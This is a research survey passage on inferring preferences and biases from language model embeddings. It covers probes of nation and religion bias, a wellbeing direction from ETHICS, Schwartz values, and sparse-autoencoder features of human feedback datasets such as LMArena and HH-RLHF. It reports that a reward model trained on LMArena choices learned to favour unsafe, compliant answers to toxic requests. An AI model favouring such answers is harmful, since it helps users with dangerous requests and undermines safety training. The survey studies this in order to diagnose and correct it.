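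Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, made the fit. They gave thirteen language models prompts that asked which of two words is more positive. At each of the two words they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. They subtracted one set from the other and fitted a logistic regression to the difference, using three harmless training sets:

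- 50 moral actions, such as helping, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing
- 150 positive and 150 negative emotions
- 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, with the larger number as the positive one

For seven of the models, the labels were the model's own answers. The other six didn't answer consistently enough, so their labels came from the human-made lists.

On test data from the same subjects as the training data, the probe was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than WEAT, and its error rate was 27% lower. The lead was largest for numbers, at 7.9 points. WEAT requires each item to belong to a fixed group, but 6 is the larger number when paired with 1 and the smaller when paired with 50. The lead was smaller when Tang and colleagues trained on one subject and tested on another, where the probe was 93% accurate and WEAT was 91% accurate.

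They then applied the probes to subjects on which a model may decline to answer, asking for example whether Italy or Ethiopia is more positive. A group's win rate is the share of pairs in which its member gets the higher score, averaged over the three probes. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Europe over Africa | West over East | Left over right | Christianity / Islam / Judaism |
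|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 58.1 / 52.1 / 40.0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 59.0% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 44.7 / 37.6 / 63.7% |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | 40.1% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 46.4 / 43.7 / 57.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 51.6% | 48.0% | 71.3% | 50.9 / 35.2 / 57.9% |
| GPT-J 6B, further trained on 4chan | 67.3% | 62.4% | 44.7% | 62.0 / 41.8 / 44.4% |

Western countries ranked higher in eleven of the thirteen models, European countries ranked above African ones in ten, and left-wing ideologies ranked higher in twelve. The paper's discussion says that nearly all the models prefer African countries to European ones, but its table and abstract show the reverse. Christianity ranked first in some models, Judaism in the others, and Islam in none.

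### Does a higher score mean a preference?

Tang and colleagues conclude that Mistral "implicitly prefers" Europe to Africa. Some evidence supports this. Mistral's probes were trained on its own answers, and they transfer between subjects as different as emotions and numbers. The results also resemble earlier findings from text generated by language models. And the scores depend on a model's training data. Further training on 4chan's far-right politics board lowered GPT-J's win rate for left-wing ideologies from 71.3% to 44.7% and raised its win rate for Europe from 51.6% to 67.3%.

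This is decent evidence that the activations contain learned associations, and that teaching a model to decline a question doesn't erase them. It is much weaker evidence of a preference. The prompt asked which word is more positive, and most people would call "holiday" more positive than "vaccination" but wouldn't always choose a holiday over a vaccination. Famine comes up more often in news reports about Ethiopia than in those about Italy. A model could learn this and still treat Italians and Ethiopians alike in everything it does. Caliskan and colleagues note that some of the associations they recovered were accurate, such as the distribution of men and women across careers.

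It is also unclear whether a probe trained on "happy" and "sad" measures positivity when it is applied to countries. The fitted vector can include anything that tends to separate happy words from sad ones. If the happy words are also more familiar, the vector may give familiarity some weight. That would do little harm on emotions, where the two traits go together, but between two equally pleasant countries, the probe would pick the more familiar one. The number probe is even harder to interpret because it isn't obvious what it would mean for Europe to resemble the larger of two numbers.

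Familiarity is a plausible cause of the scores in Tang and colleagues' study. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the internal states of three language models with and without a named country, and finds that a model given no country behaves as if given the United States. Naming the United States changed the internal state least, and naming other English-speaking countries changed it less than naming most countries did. Whether this default contributes to the scores is untested.

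The usual check on a probe is its accuracy, but this can't be measured for countries because there are no answers from the model to compare with the probe's. The win rates also don't show how closely the three probes agree. A rate of 65.6% could come from three probes at about 66% each, or from two at 90% and one at 17%. The significance tests treat comparisons as independent, although many comparisons share a country.

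Another problem is that the direction depends on the fitting algorithm and when it stops. Tang and colleagues' formula has no penalty, and Mistral's activations have 4,096 coordinates against 400 training pairs of numbers. As section 1 explained, such a fit almost never has an optimum. This undermines their argument that chance in training can't affect the direction because the fit has a single optimum. A control task would help show how much of the accuracy comes from having so many coordinates, but not what the direction means for countries.

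A later paper, *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), gives more reason to distinguish association from choice. A probe identified the nationality of the persona a model had adopted in its writing with 97% accuracy in cross-validation, and about 50% with shuffled labels. A model can tell nationalities apart this accurately without favouring any of them.

When researchers make a model choose, it can rank nationalities in the reverse of the order Tang and colleagues found. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to GPT-4o's forced choices and found that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* summarizes the full ranking, in which Nigerians come first, Germans, Britons and Americans come last, and one Nigerian life is worth roughly twenty American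 ones. GPT-4o wasn't among the thirteen models Tang and colleagues studied, and its activations aren't public, so we can't say whether it too associates Europe with happy words, which would mean its choices go against the association.

Measuring preferences with forced choices also has problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and got a ranking of countries. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, the model consistently valued all lives equally. The ranking may therefore be partly due to the question format, and a model's choices in one format may not predict its choices in another.

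Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) report results closer to those of Tang and colleagues in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. They gave four language models five tests based on 722 records of the UN Security Council. Overall, the models portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive than the chosen baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive. The size and form of the bias varied by test and model.

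How much bias a study finds depends on its baseline. Tang and colleagues count any departure from a 50% win rate as bias. Choi and colleagues argue that countries behave differently, so a model's picture of a country should be compared with that country's record. In one test, the model votes as a country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that failed, and the researchers compare its votes with the real ones. In another, they ask the model to suppose that a permanent member had vetoed resolutions that in fact passed, and they count answers naming a country as bias against it. The models mostly named Russia. This test is less convincing because Russia has a long record of vetoes, so a well-informed person with no bias might well make the same guess.

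## Pleasant and unpleasant scenarios: a wellbeing direction in off-the-shelf embeddings

Tang and colleagues trained their probes to recognize positive words before applying them to countries. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary text embeddings already have a direction for human wellbeing that can be found with almost no training. They embedded thousands of everyday scenarios, found the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and checked whether the more pleasant scenario in each pair lies further along it. With one embedding model, this was true for 73.9% of pairs.

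### The scenarios and the pipeline

The pairs come from ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 examples that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced to test language models on moral knowledge. One of its five parts covers utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise wellbeing, and treats wellbeing as pleasantness. Crowd workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them as a typical person from the US would. Other workers ranked them again, and sets with substantial disagreement were removed. About 23,000 pairs remained, with 14,000 for training, 5,000 for testing and 4,000 in a harder test set.

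In one pair of scenarios, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums. The word "hurt" is enough to identify the less pleasant scenario. In another pair, someone eats either an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) because it looks tasty and sweet, but it is sour. The emotional words are the same in both scenarios, so one has to know what a Tide pod is to tell which is less pleasant.

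Freire and colleagues processed the pairs in four steps:

1. Embed each scenario, either as it stands or inside a prompt such as "How pleasant is the following scenario?"
2. Shift and rescale every coordinate so that it has mean zero and variance one.
3. Find the principal components, without using the rankings, and keep the first k.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the ranking of each pair from its k component scores.

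With k = 1, the rankings are used mainly to determine which end of the component is pleasant. The regression also fits a threshold, the intercept, despite the advice in section 1 to leave it out. With k = 300, the regression fits 300 weights β_j, and the sum of β_j v_j over the components v_j is a preference vector. This vector represents the crowd workers' preferences, since the embedding model makes no choices at any stage.

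### Components first or subtraction first

Freire and colleagues ran step 3 in two ways. In single mode, they found the principal components of the individual scenarios' embeddings, then subtracted one scenario's component scores from the other's. In paired mode, they subtracted the embeddings first, then found the principal components of the differences. The order makes no difference for a fixed direction, as shown in section 1, but the two modes use different directions. This is because principal components depend on variance, and subtraction changes which directions have the most variance.

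Suppose that embeddings vary with topic along one direction, with a variance of 4, and with pleasantness along another, with a variance of 1, and that the two scenarios in a pair always share a topic. In single mode, the first component is topic. Both scenarios in a pair have the same score on it, so it can't predict which is more pleasant. In paired mode, subtraction cancels topic and doubles the variance of pleasantness to 2, so pleasantness is the first component. If the pairs were random, subtraction would double both variances and the two modes would find the same components. The choice of mode also matters less as k grows. In this example, both modes include pleasantness when k is 2.

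Paired mode's average accuracy was equal to or slightly higher than single mode's in every family of models, and Freire and colleagues draw only a "low-confidence conclusion" that pairing helps. One might expect a larger advantage, since ETHICS pairs often share most of their wording. The 73.9% came from single mode, using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and no added prompt, so the largest component there can't have been mostly topic. A likely reason is that the many topics, such as toothbrushes, exams and dogs, each shift an embedding in a different direction, while pleasantness may shift it in roughly the same direction every time.

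*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an earlier account, emphasized the difference between paired and single mode more, reporting best one-component accuracies of 73.7% and 68.4% respectively. That version included prompts containing both scenarios, of the form "S is more pleasant than T", and subtracted the embedding of the same prompt with S and T swapped. This difference can't be split into a score for each text. The 2024 paper left those prompts out.

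A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the work appeared as *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, asked whether shifting the data to mean zero had helped. In single mode the shift makes no difference, because it cancels when the scores are subtracted. In paired mode it could do harm if the more pleasant scenario always came first, because the average difference would then be μ, the mean difference from section 2, and the shift would remove it. Putting the scenarios in random order avoids this by keeping the average close to zero.

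### How good is 73.9%?

Freire and colleagues compared their result with that of BERT-large, a 2018 language model that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* had fine-tuned on the training pairs. The fine-tuning used a logistic loss on differences in score, which makes the fine-tuned model a small reward model in the sense of section 1. The table adds other results from the same two papers.

| Method | Test set | Hard test set |
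|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| First component, text-embedding-ada-002 | 73.9% | – |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| Best result with 300 components | 81.84% | – |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 81.9% | 67.4% |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, as Freire and colleagues mention, GPT-4 had reached 88% through prompting alone.

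One direction, found without the rankings, nearly matches BERT-large, which was trained on all of them, but BERT-large is a weak baseline. Averaging the embeddings of a scenario's words, which ignores their order, gets nearly three quarters of the way from guessing to BERT-large's accuracy. On the hard test set, BERT-large does no better than guessing, partly because the set comes from adversarial filtering, which favours examples that models get wrong. Freire and colleagues tested only on the ordinary set, so we don't know whether the first component would do any better on the hard one.

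The 73.9% is also a high result among 140 combinations of fourteen models, five prompts and two modes. Accuracy varied more between prompts with few components than with many. In the 2023 account, a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. For Microsoft's DeBERTa models, a few components did only slightly better than guessing. Pleasantness can therefore be present in an embedding without being its largest component.

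The search for components also involved supervision through the choice of data, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. Crowd workers wrote these scenarios to vary in pleasantness, so the first component was likely to reflect it. In a collection of news reports or contracts, the first component would probably be something else.

### Wellbeing, sentiment or goodness in general

A direction that picks the more pleasant scenario might only be tracking sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the words. One could test this by fitting a direction to positive and negative film reviews and applying it unchanged to the ETHICS pairs. If it also scored about 74%, there would be little reason to call the first component a wellbeing direction. A much lower score would suggest that the component captures something more specific. A stronger test would use pairs in which tone and outcome disagree. For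 example, "I laughed all the way through that horrible film" describes a more pleasant experience than "I gladly lent my savings to a charming man who vanished", even though the second sentence has the more positive adjective.

We should expect the first component of scenarios like these to be a broad direction that tracks pleasantness, whether or not the embedding model represents wellbeing as a separate concept. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales, such as soft–hard or kind–cruel, mostly reduce to three dimensions, the first of which is good versus bad. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found something similar in the word embeddings inside language models. They built 28 directions from pairs of antonyms and projected 301 words onto them. Three components preserved between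 40% and 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the directions had been unrelated. In all three sizes of Google's Gemma model they examined, bad–good contributed most to the first component. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that pleasantness and enjoyment also drive the first component when people or language models rate emotional situations.

No one seems to have repeated Freire and colleagues' experiment with current embedding models. The closest test is in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), which examines whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and made versions of each with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Cho and colleagues then computed a moral direction and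 a grammatical direction, each the difference between the averages of good and bad examples. In text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI's successor to ada-002, the sentences' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.80, and Gemini's embeddings gave similar results.

Some evaluative directions may be cleaner than others. In the language models whose activations Cho and colleagues could inspect, the grammatical direction picked up moral content, but not the reverse. A wellbeing direction could likewise be fairly clean, even if directions for other kinds of good pick up wellbeing. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to check this using ETHICS itself. If a model reduced all of ethics to one good–bad dimension, a probe trained on any one of the five parts of ETHICS should transfer equally well to the others.

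Even a direction that tracked pleasantness perfectly would leave out much of wellbeing, since some unpleasant experiences, such as having a tooth filled, are usually worth it. Another LessWrong commenter objected that the dataset has little to do with human values, and that a direction for it is about as relevant to alignment as a direction for how chair-like something is. The authors replied that how well models represent even a simple notion of utility is an empirical question. They left open whether the models' knowledge of utility is robust enough to serve as an optimisation target. I think the objection is right about the word "wellbeing", but it doesn't affect the narrower finding about pleasantness.

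### A moral direction in BERT

Freire and colleagues' method has a precedent in work on morality. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) looked for a moral counterpart to Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction. They put 65 actions, such as smiling, lying and murdering, into questions like "Should I lie?" and averaged each action's embeddings over several phrasings. They had no natural pairs to subtract, so they found the principal components of these averages, as in single mode, and took the first as the moral direction.

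Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. The first principal component explained 25.64% of the variance in BERT's embeddings, and its scores correlated well with people's moral judgements in two user studies. In the Universal Sentence Encoder's embeddings, the first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance, and no single moral direction stood out.

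The 2019 scores suggest that the direction mixes morality with pleasantness. With the sign set so that higher means more moral, "smile" scores 7.4, "have fun" 3.8, "kill time" 2.3, "help old people" 1.8 and "be moral" 0.6. Few people would rank killing time above helping old people on moral grounds. The score for "kill time" also shows that the score depends on more than the verb, since "kill" on its own is among the most negative actions.

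The choice of verbs may be partly responsible. The study's lists of "dos" and "don'ts" came from associations with general positive words, such as "rainbow" and "vacation", and negative ones, such as "vomit" and "cancer". Schramowski and colleagues checked the verbs against AFINN, a lexicon that rates emotional tone from −5 to 5. Among the verbs it covers, the dos averaged 2.34 and the don'ts −2.37. They took this as confirmation of the lists, but it also means that tone alone could separate the dos from the don'ts. The user studies can't fully distinguish moral judgment from tone, because most serious wrongs are also unpleasant to read about.

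### Values from survey questions

One good–bad direction can't represent conflicts between things people consider good, such as independence and conformity. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A standard questionnaire measures 19 of these values with 57 items, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time." In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the circle from embeddings of the items, without any respondents.

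The raw embeddings produced hardly any negative correlations, even between opposing values, because the items share so much language. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. Some negative correlations must then appear, whatever the items are about, because the adjusted vectors add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them is exactly −1/56. The evidence is therefore which values come out as opposed, rather than the fact that some do.

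The correlations between values in the embeddings match human data well. Across the 171 pairs formed by the 19 values, they had a correlation of 0.74 with the correlations from respondents in 49 countries, which accounts for 55% of the variance. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings also showed a rough circle, with the power values roughly opposite concern for other people and nature. These results come from the best of five embedding models. The questionnaire is available online, so it may have been in the models' training data, along with discussions of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they gave the models no information about what they were trying to reconstruct, but training on the theory could have shaped the embeddings anyway.

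Unlike Freire and colleagues' pipeline, this method uses no rankings, not even to choose a sign. It can therefore show that independence and conformity are opposed, but not which of them anyone prefers. Two people with opposite priorities would answer the same 57 items, so the embeddings would be identical for both.

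## What annotators reward: seven human feedback datasets

Chatbot developers train reward models on annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model can predict these choices fairly well, but it doesn't show what the winning answers have in common. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* by breaking embedding differences into named features.

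"Reading Preferences from Differences of Text Embeddings" studies seven datasets. LMArena is a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. HH-RLHF consists of conversations collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talk with language models about their values. The Reddit dataset consists of pairs of comments on the same post, and the winner is the comment with at least twice as many upvotes as the other. PKU-SafeRLHF is mainly about safety, and the last dataset is the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 language models.

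### Three steps from differences to named features

The first step is to embed both responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which has 1,536 coordinates, and subtract. (Movva and colleagues also tried joining the two embeddings end to end, the alternative that section 1 advised against, and it predicted choices less well.) They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which approximates each one as

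e(A) − e(B) ≈ Σ a_j d_j,

where the d_j are 32 learned directions and, on average, only about four of the strengths a_j are nonzero for any given pair. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive strengths. On differences, that would produce one feature for "A has more emojis" and another for "B has more emojis". Movva and colleagues allow negative strengths, so one feature can cover both cases, with zero meaning that the responses don't differ in this respect.

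Sinha and colleagues used 4,096 features for the internal states of language models, far more than the 32 used here. Two answers to the same prompt differ in fewer ways than texts in general. Increasing the number to 128 didn't improve predictions, and more of the features duplicated one another. But it raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, so the choice of 32 depends partly on how much detail one wants to read.

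The second step names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and briefly describes what distinguishes A from B. It does this five times with different pairs. For each description, a smaller model then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and a_j. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

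This test addresses the problem from section 1 that anyone who reads a handful of top-scoring texts will find a theme in them, because an imagined theme should fail on new pairs. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 12.7 when the same procedure used the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance, and 4.9 when it used principal components. The test is fairly easy to pass, however. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Many descriptions are clearly rough, although even a perfect one wouldn't reach 1, because the verdicts record only which response has more of something, while a_j also records how much.

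The third step brings in the annotators' choices, with a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j a_j + γℓ).

Here ℓ is the difference in word count and α is an intercept. Both a_j and ℓ are rescaled to have a standard deviation of one, so increasing the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(β_j). (The paper mistakenly says that this multiplies the log-odds. It adds β_j to them.) In Community Alignment, for example, the feature "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options" has an average β of −0.28 across annotators, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 0.76.

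The paper also reports that the same feature changes the win rate by −34 percentage points, which sounds like a larger effect. This number is the difference in A's win rate between pairs in which A has more of the feature and pairs in which B has more of it, at equal length. Because the order of the responses is random, the two win rates add up to about 100%, so −34 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time.

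The two numbers agree because the feature is rare, and for a rare feature a small β can correspond to a large change in win rate. If the feature had the same strength in each of the 13% of pairs where it is active, that strength would be 1/√0.13 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations, and going from "more in B" to "more in A" would be a change of 5.5 standard deviations. Multiplying by the β of −0.28 gives a change of −1.55 in log-odds, which lowers the win rate from about 68% to 32%.

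Controlling for length matters because many features make an answer longer. Movva and colleagues report that without the control, features resembling length show up as preferences. With it, β_j compares answers with the same number of words. But the regression adjusts for nothing else, so β_j also includes the effects of other traits that tend to accompany feature j. In the terms of section 2, β_j is closer to a pattern than to a filter. As a partial check, Movva and colleagues took five datasets and, for each, put the ten strongest features into a single regression; 47 of the 50 features were still significant.

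### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues define a dataset's measurable preferences as the features along which its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences as the features that predict which response annotators prefer. The first two steps don't use annotators' choices, so a developer can list the measurable preferences before paying for annotation.

The distinction is useful because we can't learn a preference from a dataset whose pairs never vary along the relevant axis. Suppose the two answers in every pair reflect either both secular or both traditional values. Then no embedding difference has a component along the secular–traditional direction, so neither does w (see section 1). The weight would be zero whether the annotators were devout, hostile to religion or indifferent.

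PRISM and Community Alignment show that the way responses are generated affects how they differ. Annotators in both datasets had the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, which differ mostly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ much more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations, or optimism versus criticism. None of PRISM's named features concerns sustainability, so we can't tell from them whether PRISM's annotators would have reacted to it as Community Alignment's did.

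However, a missing feature doesn't prove that the pairs never vary in that respect. The autoencoder has only 32 directions, which capture common differences, so it may not learn one for a contrast that occurs in a few hundred pairs out of tens of thousands.

### How much the features explain

To see how much information survives the compression, Movva and colleagues predicted choices from all 32 features together. They compared the result with a regression on the full embedding differences and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter language model. They report AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which A won gets a higher prediction for A than a randomly chosen pair in which B won.

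| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features keep 84% of the full embeddings' gain over chance and 67% of the reward model's, but the results vary widely across datasets. On LMArena the features do almost as well as the reward model, while on HH-RLHF they get only 30% of its gain. The reward model is itself far from perfect, so a feature list can contain most of what is predictable about the choices and still leave much of each choice unexplained.

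Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. The model found a match in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features pick out things annotators notice. The test doesn't show whether the features' signs are right, because they told the model to ignore direction. Praise for mentioning sustainability would count as a match even for a sustainability feature that lowers the win rate. The 33.3% rate also shows how easily a broad description matches an explanation by accident.

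### What wins in each dataset

These are some of the largest effects, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
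| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply | +44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

The preference for direct answers and structured formatting recurs across datasets and matches earlier research, which suggests that the method works. Other results show the limits of short descriptions. On Reddit, the two features with the largest effects are "concise, direct advice" (+31) and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" (+29). Redditors can't simply want both shorter and longer comments, especially when the regression holds length constant, so the two features must measure something that their descriptions don't fully capture. Finding out what would require reading the comments. Movva and colleagues likewise recommend treating descriptions as a starting point.

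Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features can't be compared directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore wrote a common list of features and had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly prefer an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM is a preference against it. A critical stance that stresses harms does well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

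These groups of people may not have opposite tastes, since the same person might enjoy a joke under a Reddit post and dislike one in reply to a question about abortion. The difference still matters because developers often train on several datasets at once. If informality has a weight of 0.5 in one dataset and −0.5 in another of the same size, a single vector fitted to both will give it a weight near zero, which describes neither dataset.

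Annotators can also disagree within a dataset. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how β_j varies from person to person. For narrative prose instead of lists, the mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42, by far the largest spread of any feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, even though it lowers the win rate more than any other feature in the dataset. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this one feature, learned from 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on their other conversations by about 1%. The gain is small, but the method doesn't change the weights on political or moral features, so developers could tune a chatbot to someone's preference for paragraphs without also tuning it to flatter their politics.

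### Sustainability: a correct coefficient and a wrong reading

Movva and colleagues doubted that the −34 for sustainability meant Community Alignment's annotators don't care about the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they went back to the pairs. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Annotators seem to have rejected these responses for changing the subject.

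The pairs came out this way because Community Alignment generated them with a model told to express diverse values, and such a model will sometimes put environmental values into an answer about evening wear. The coefficient correctly describes these pairs, but learning how annotators feel about sustainability when it is relevant would require other prompts, such as questions about heating a house.

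Irrelevance may not fully explain this, because Movva and colleagues also found that the effect of this feature differs significantly with annotators' politics and country. That is consistent with most people disliking the digression and some also disliking the message. The mean weight is −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about one annotator in ten rewards mentions of sustainability.

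A reward model trained on these data could wrongly learn to penalize sustainability whatever the question. This is especially hard to avoid with a linear score w·e(x), since adding the same sustainability component to an embedding lowers the score by the same amount whether the question was about evening wear or home insulation. Similarly, HH-RLHF's annotators prefer direct answers over clarifying questions and expressions of uncertainty, probably because they want help, but a model could learn from this never to express any uncertainty.

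### Relabelling the refusals

On LMArena, the strongest preference is against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response correctly declined a toxic request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the second. The preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused can't fully explain it. But LMArena users judge answers to their own requests. Someone who has just asked for explicit fiction is likely to prefer getting it, which tells us little about what other users would choose.

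The feature also identifies which pairs show the preference, so one can change those pairs and test the effect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's choices and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained the model again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

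This is stronger evidence than a regression coefficient, because it shows that changing a small, identifiable set of choices changes what a reward model learns. But the relabelled model still gets most of the safety questions wrong. Swapping labels also replaces people's choices with the developer's policy, rather than correcting errors in how those choices were recorded. That may well be justified, but it is different from learning people's preferences.

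The swap also affects LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by Elo, a rescaled Bradley-Terry score. After relabelling, the scores of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. A model with a lead of that size would beat its opponent about 66% of the time.

### What embeddings omit about correctness

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, before fitting anything. They reasoned that correctness may decide those choices and that text embeddings are "unlikely to encode correctness". Their evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the gap between features and reward models, which they suggest may partly reflect whether an answer is correct for its particular prompt.

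The gap to the reward model is largest on HH-RLHF. Compressing the embeddings into 32 features lowers AUC from 0.647 to 0.587. Without compression, adding terms that let the effect of a response depend on its prompt raises AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Some of the remaining gap to the reward model's 0.789 may come from correctness, but it could come from anything that a fine-tuned model can infer and a frozen embedding lacks. Objective questions had already been removed, so the comparison uses only prompts on which correctness probably matters least.

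A more basic problem is that, for many questions, correctness depends on the prompt, which a score based on the response alone can't take into account. If "yes" is the right answer to one question and "no" to another, any fixed w that scores "yes" above "no" gets the first right and the second wrong. Embedding the prompt together with the response doesn't solve this, because both texts contain the prompt and subtraction largely cancels it. This cancellation may be why including the prompt barely improved Movva and colleagues' predictions, although they suggest instead that responses usually imply the important details of the prompt.

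An embedding could in principle record that a self-contained statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. But the same sentence with "Sydney" has almost the same topic, wording and tone, so its embedding is likely to be very similar. A language model's internal activations may be a better place to look for signs of truth. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from sparse features of such activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it links four of its ten most prominent features to judging whether statements are correct. Some of these links are looser than others, as one feature is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" while another is about jokes and pranks.

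*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) found that people's preference scores under-represent factuality. A vector fitted to those scores would therefore give factuality too little weight, even if the embedding encoded it well.

### Choosing the features in advance

A preference model can account for correctness by having a language model score it directly. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 features of a good or bad answer, including factuality, readability, relevance and bias. A language model reads the prompt and the response and scores each feature. Go and colleagues then subtract one response's scores from the other's and fit a logistic regression to the differences, as in section 1, except that each coordinate is named from the start. With length added, the model has 14 weights.

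So few weights leave little room for overfitting. Go and colleagues trained two compositional models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, and did the same with two ordinary reward models. They used the first model of each kind to pick the best of up to 256 answers, then compared its score for that answer with the second model's. The scores stayed much closer together for the compositional models. The researchers also had each kind of model pick the best of 16 answers and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random answer from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's pick beat the random answer 74% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick did so 59% of the time, with both built on the same language model. On a dataset of forum answers, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

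Because the features are named in advance, the regression can only find what someone thought to list. None of the 13 features is about sustainability or refusing toxic requests, so this model could not have found either of Movva and colleagues' most striking results. Some of the names also explain very little. A large weight on "helpfulness", for example, would mostly tell us that people prefer answers they find helpful. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, also starts from named features, but sorts them into those that developers want a reward model to learn and those that might spoil it. This makes the results easier to act on, though they still depend on the list.

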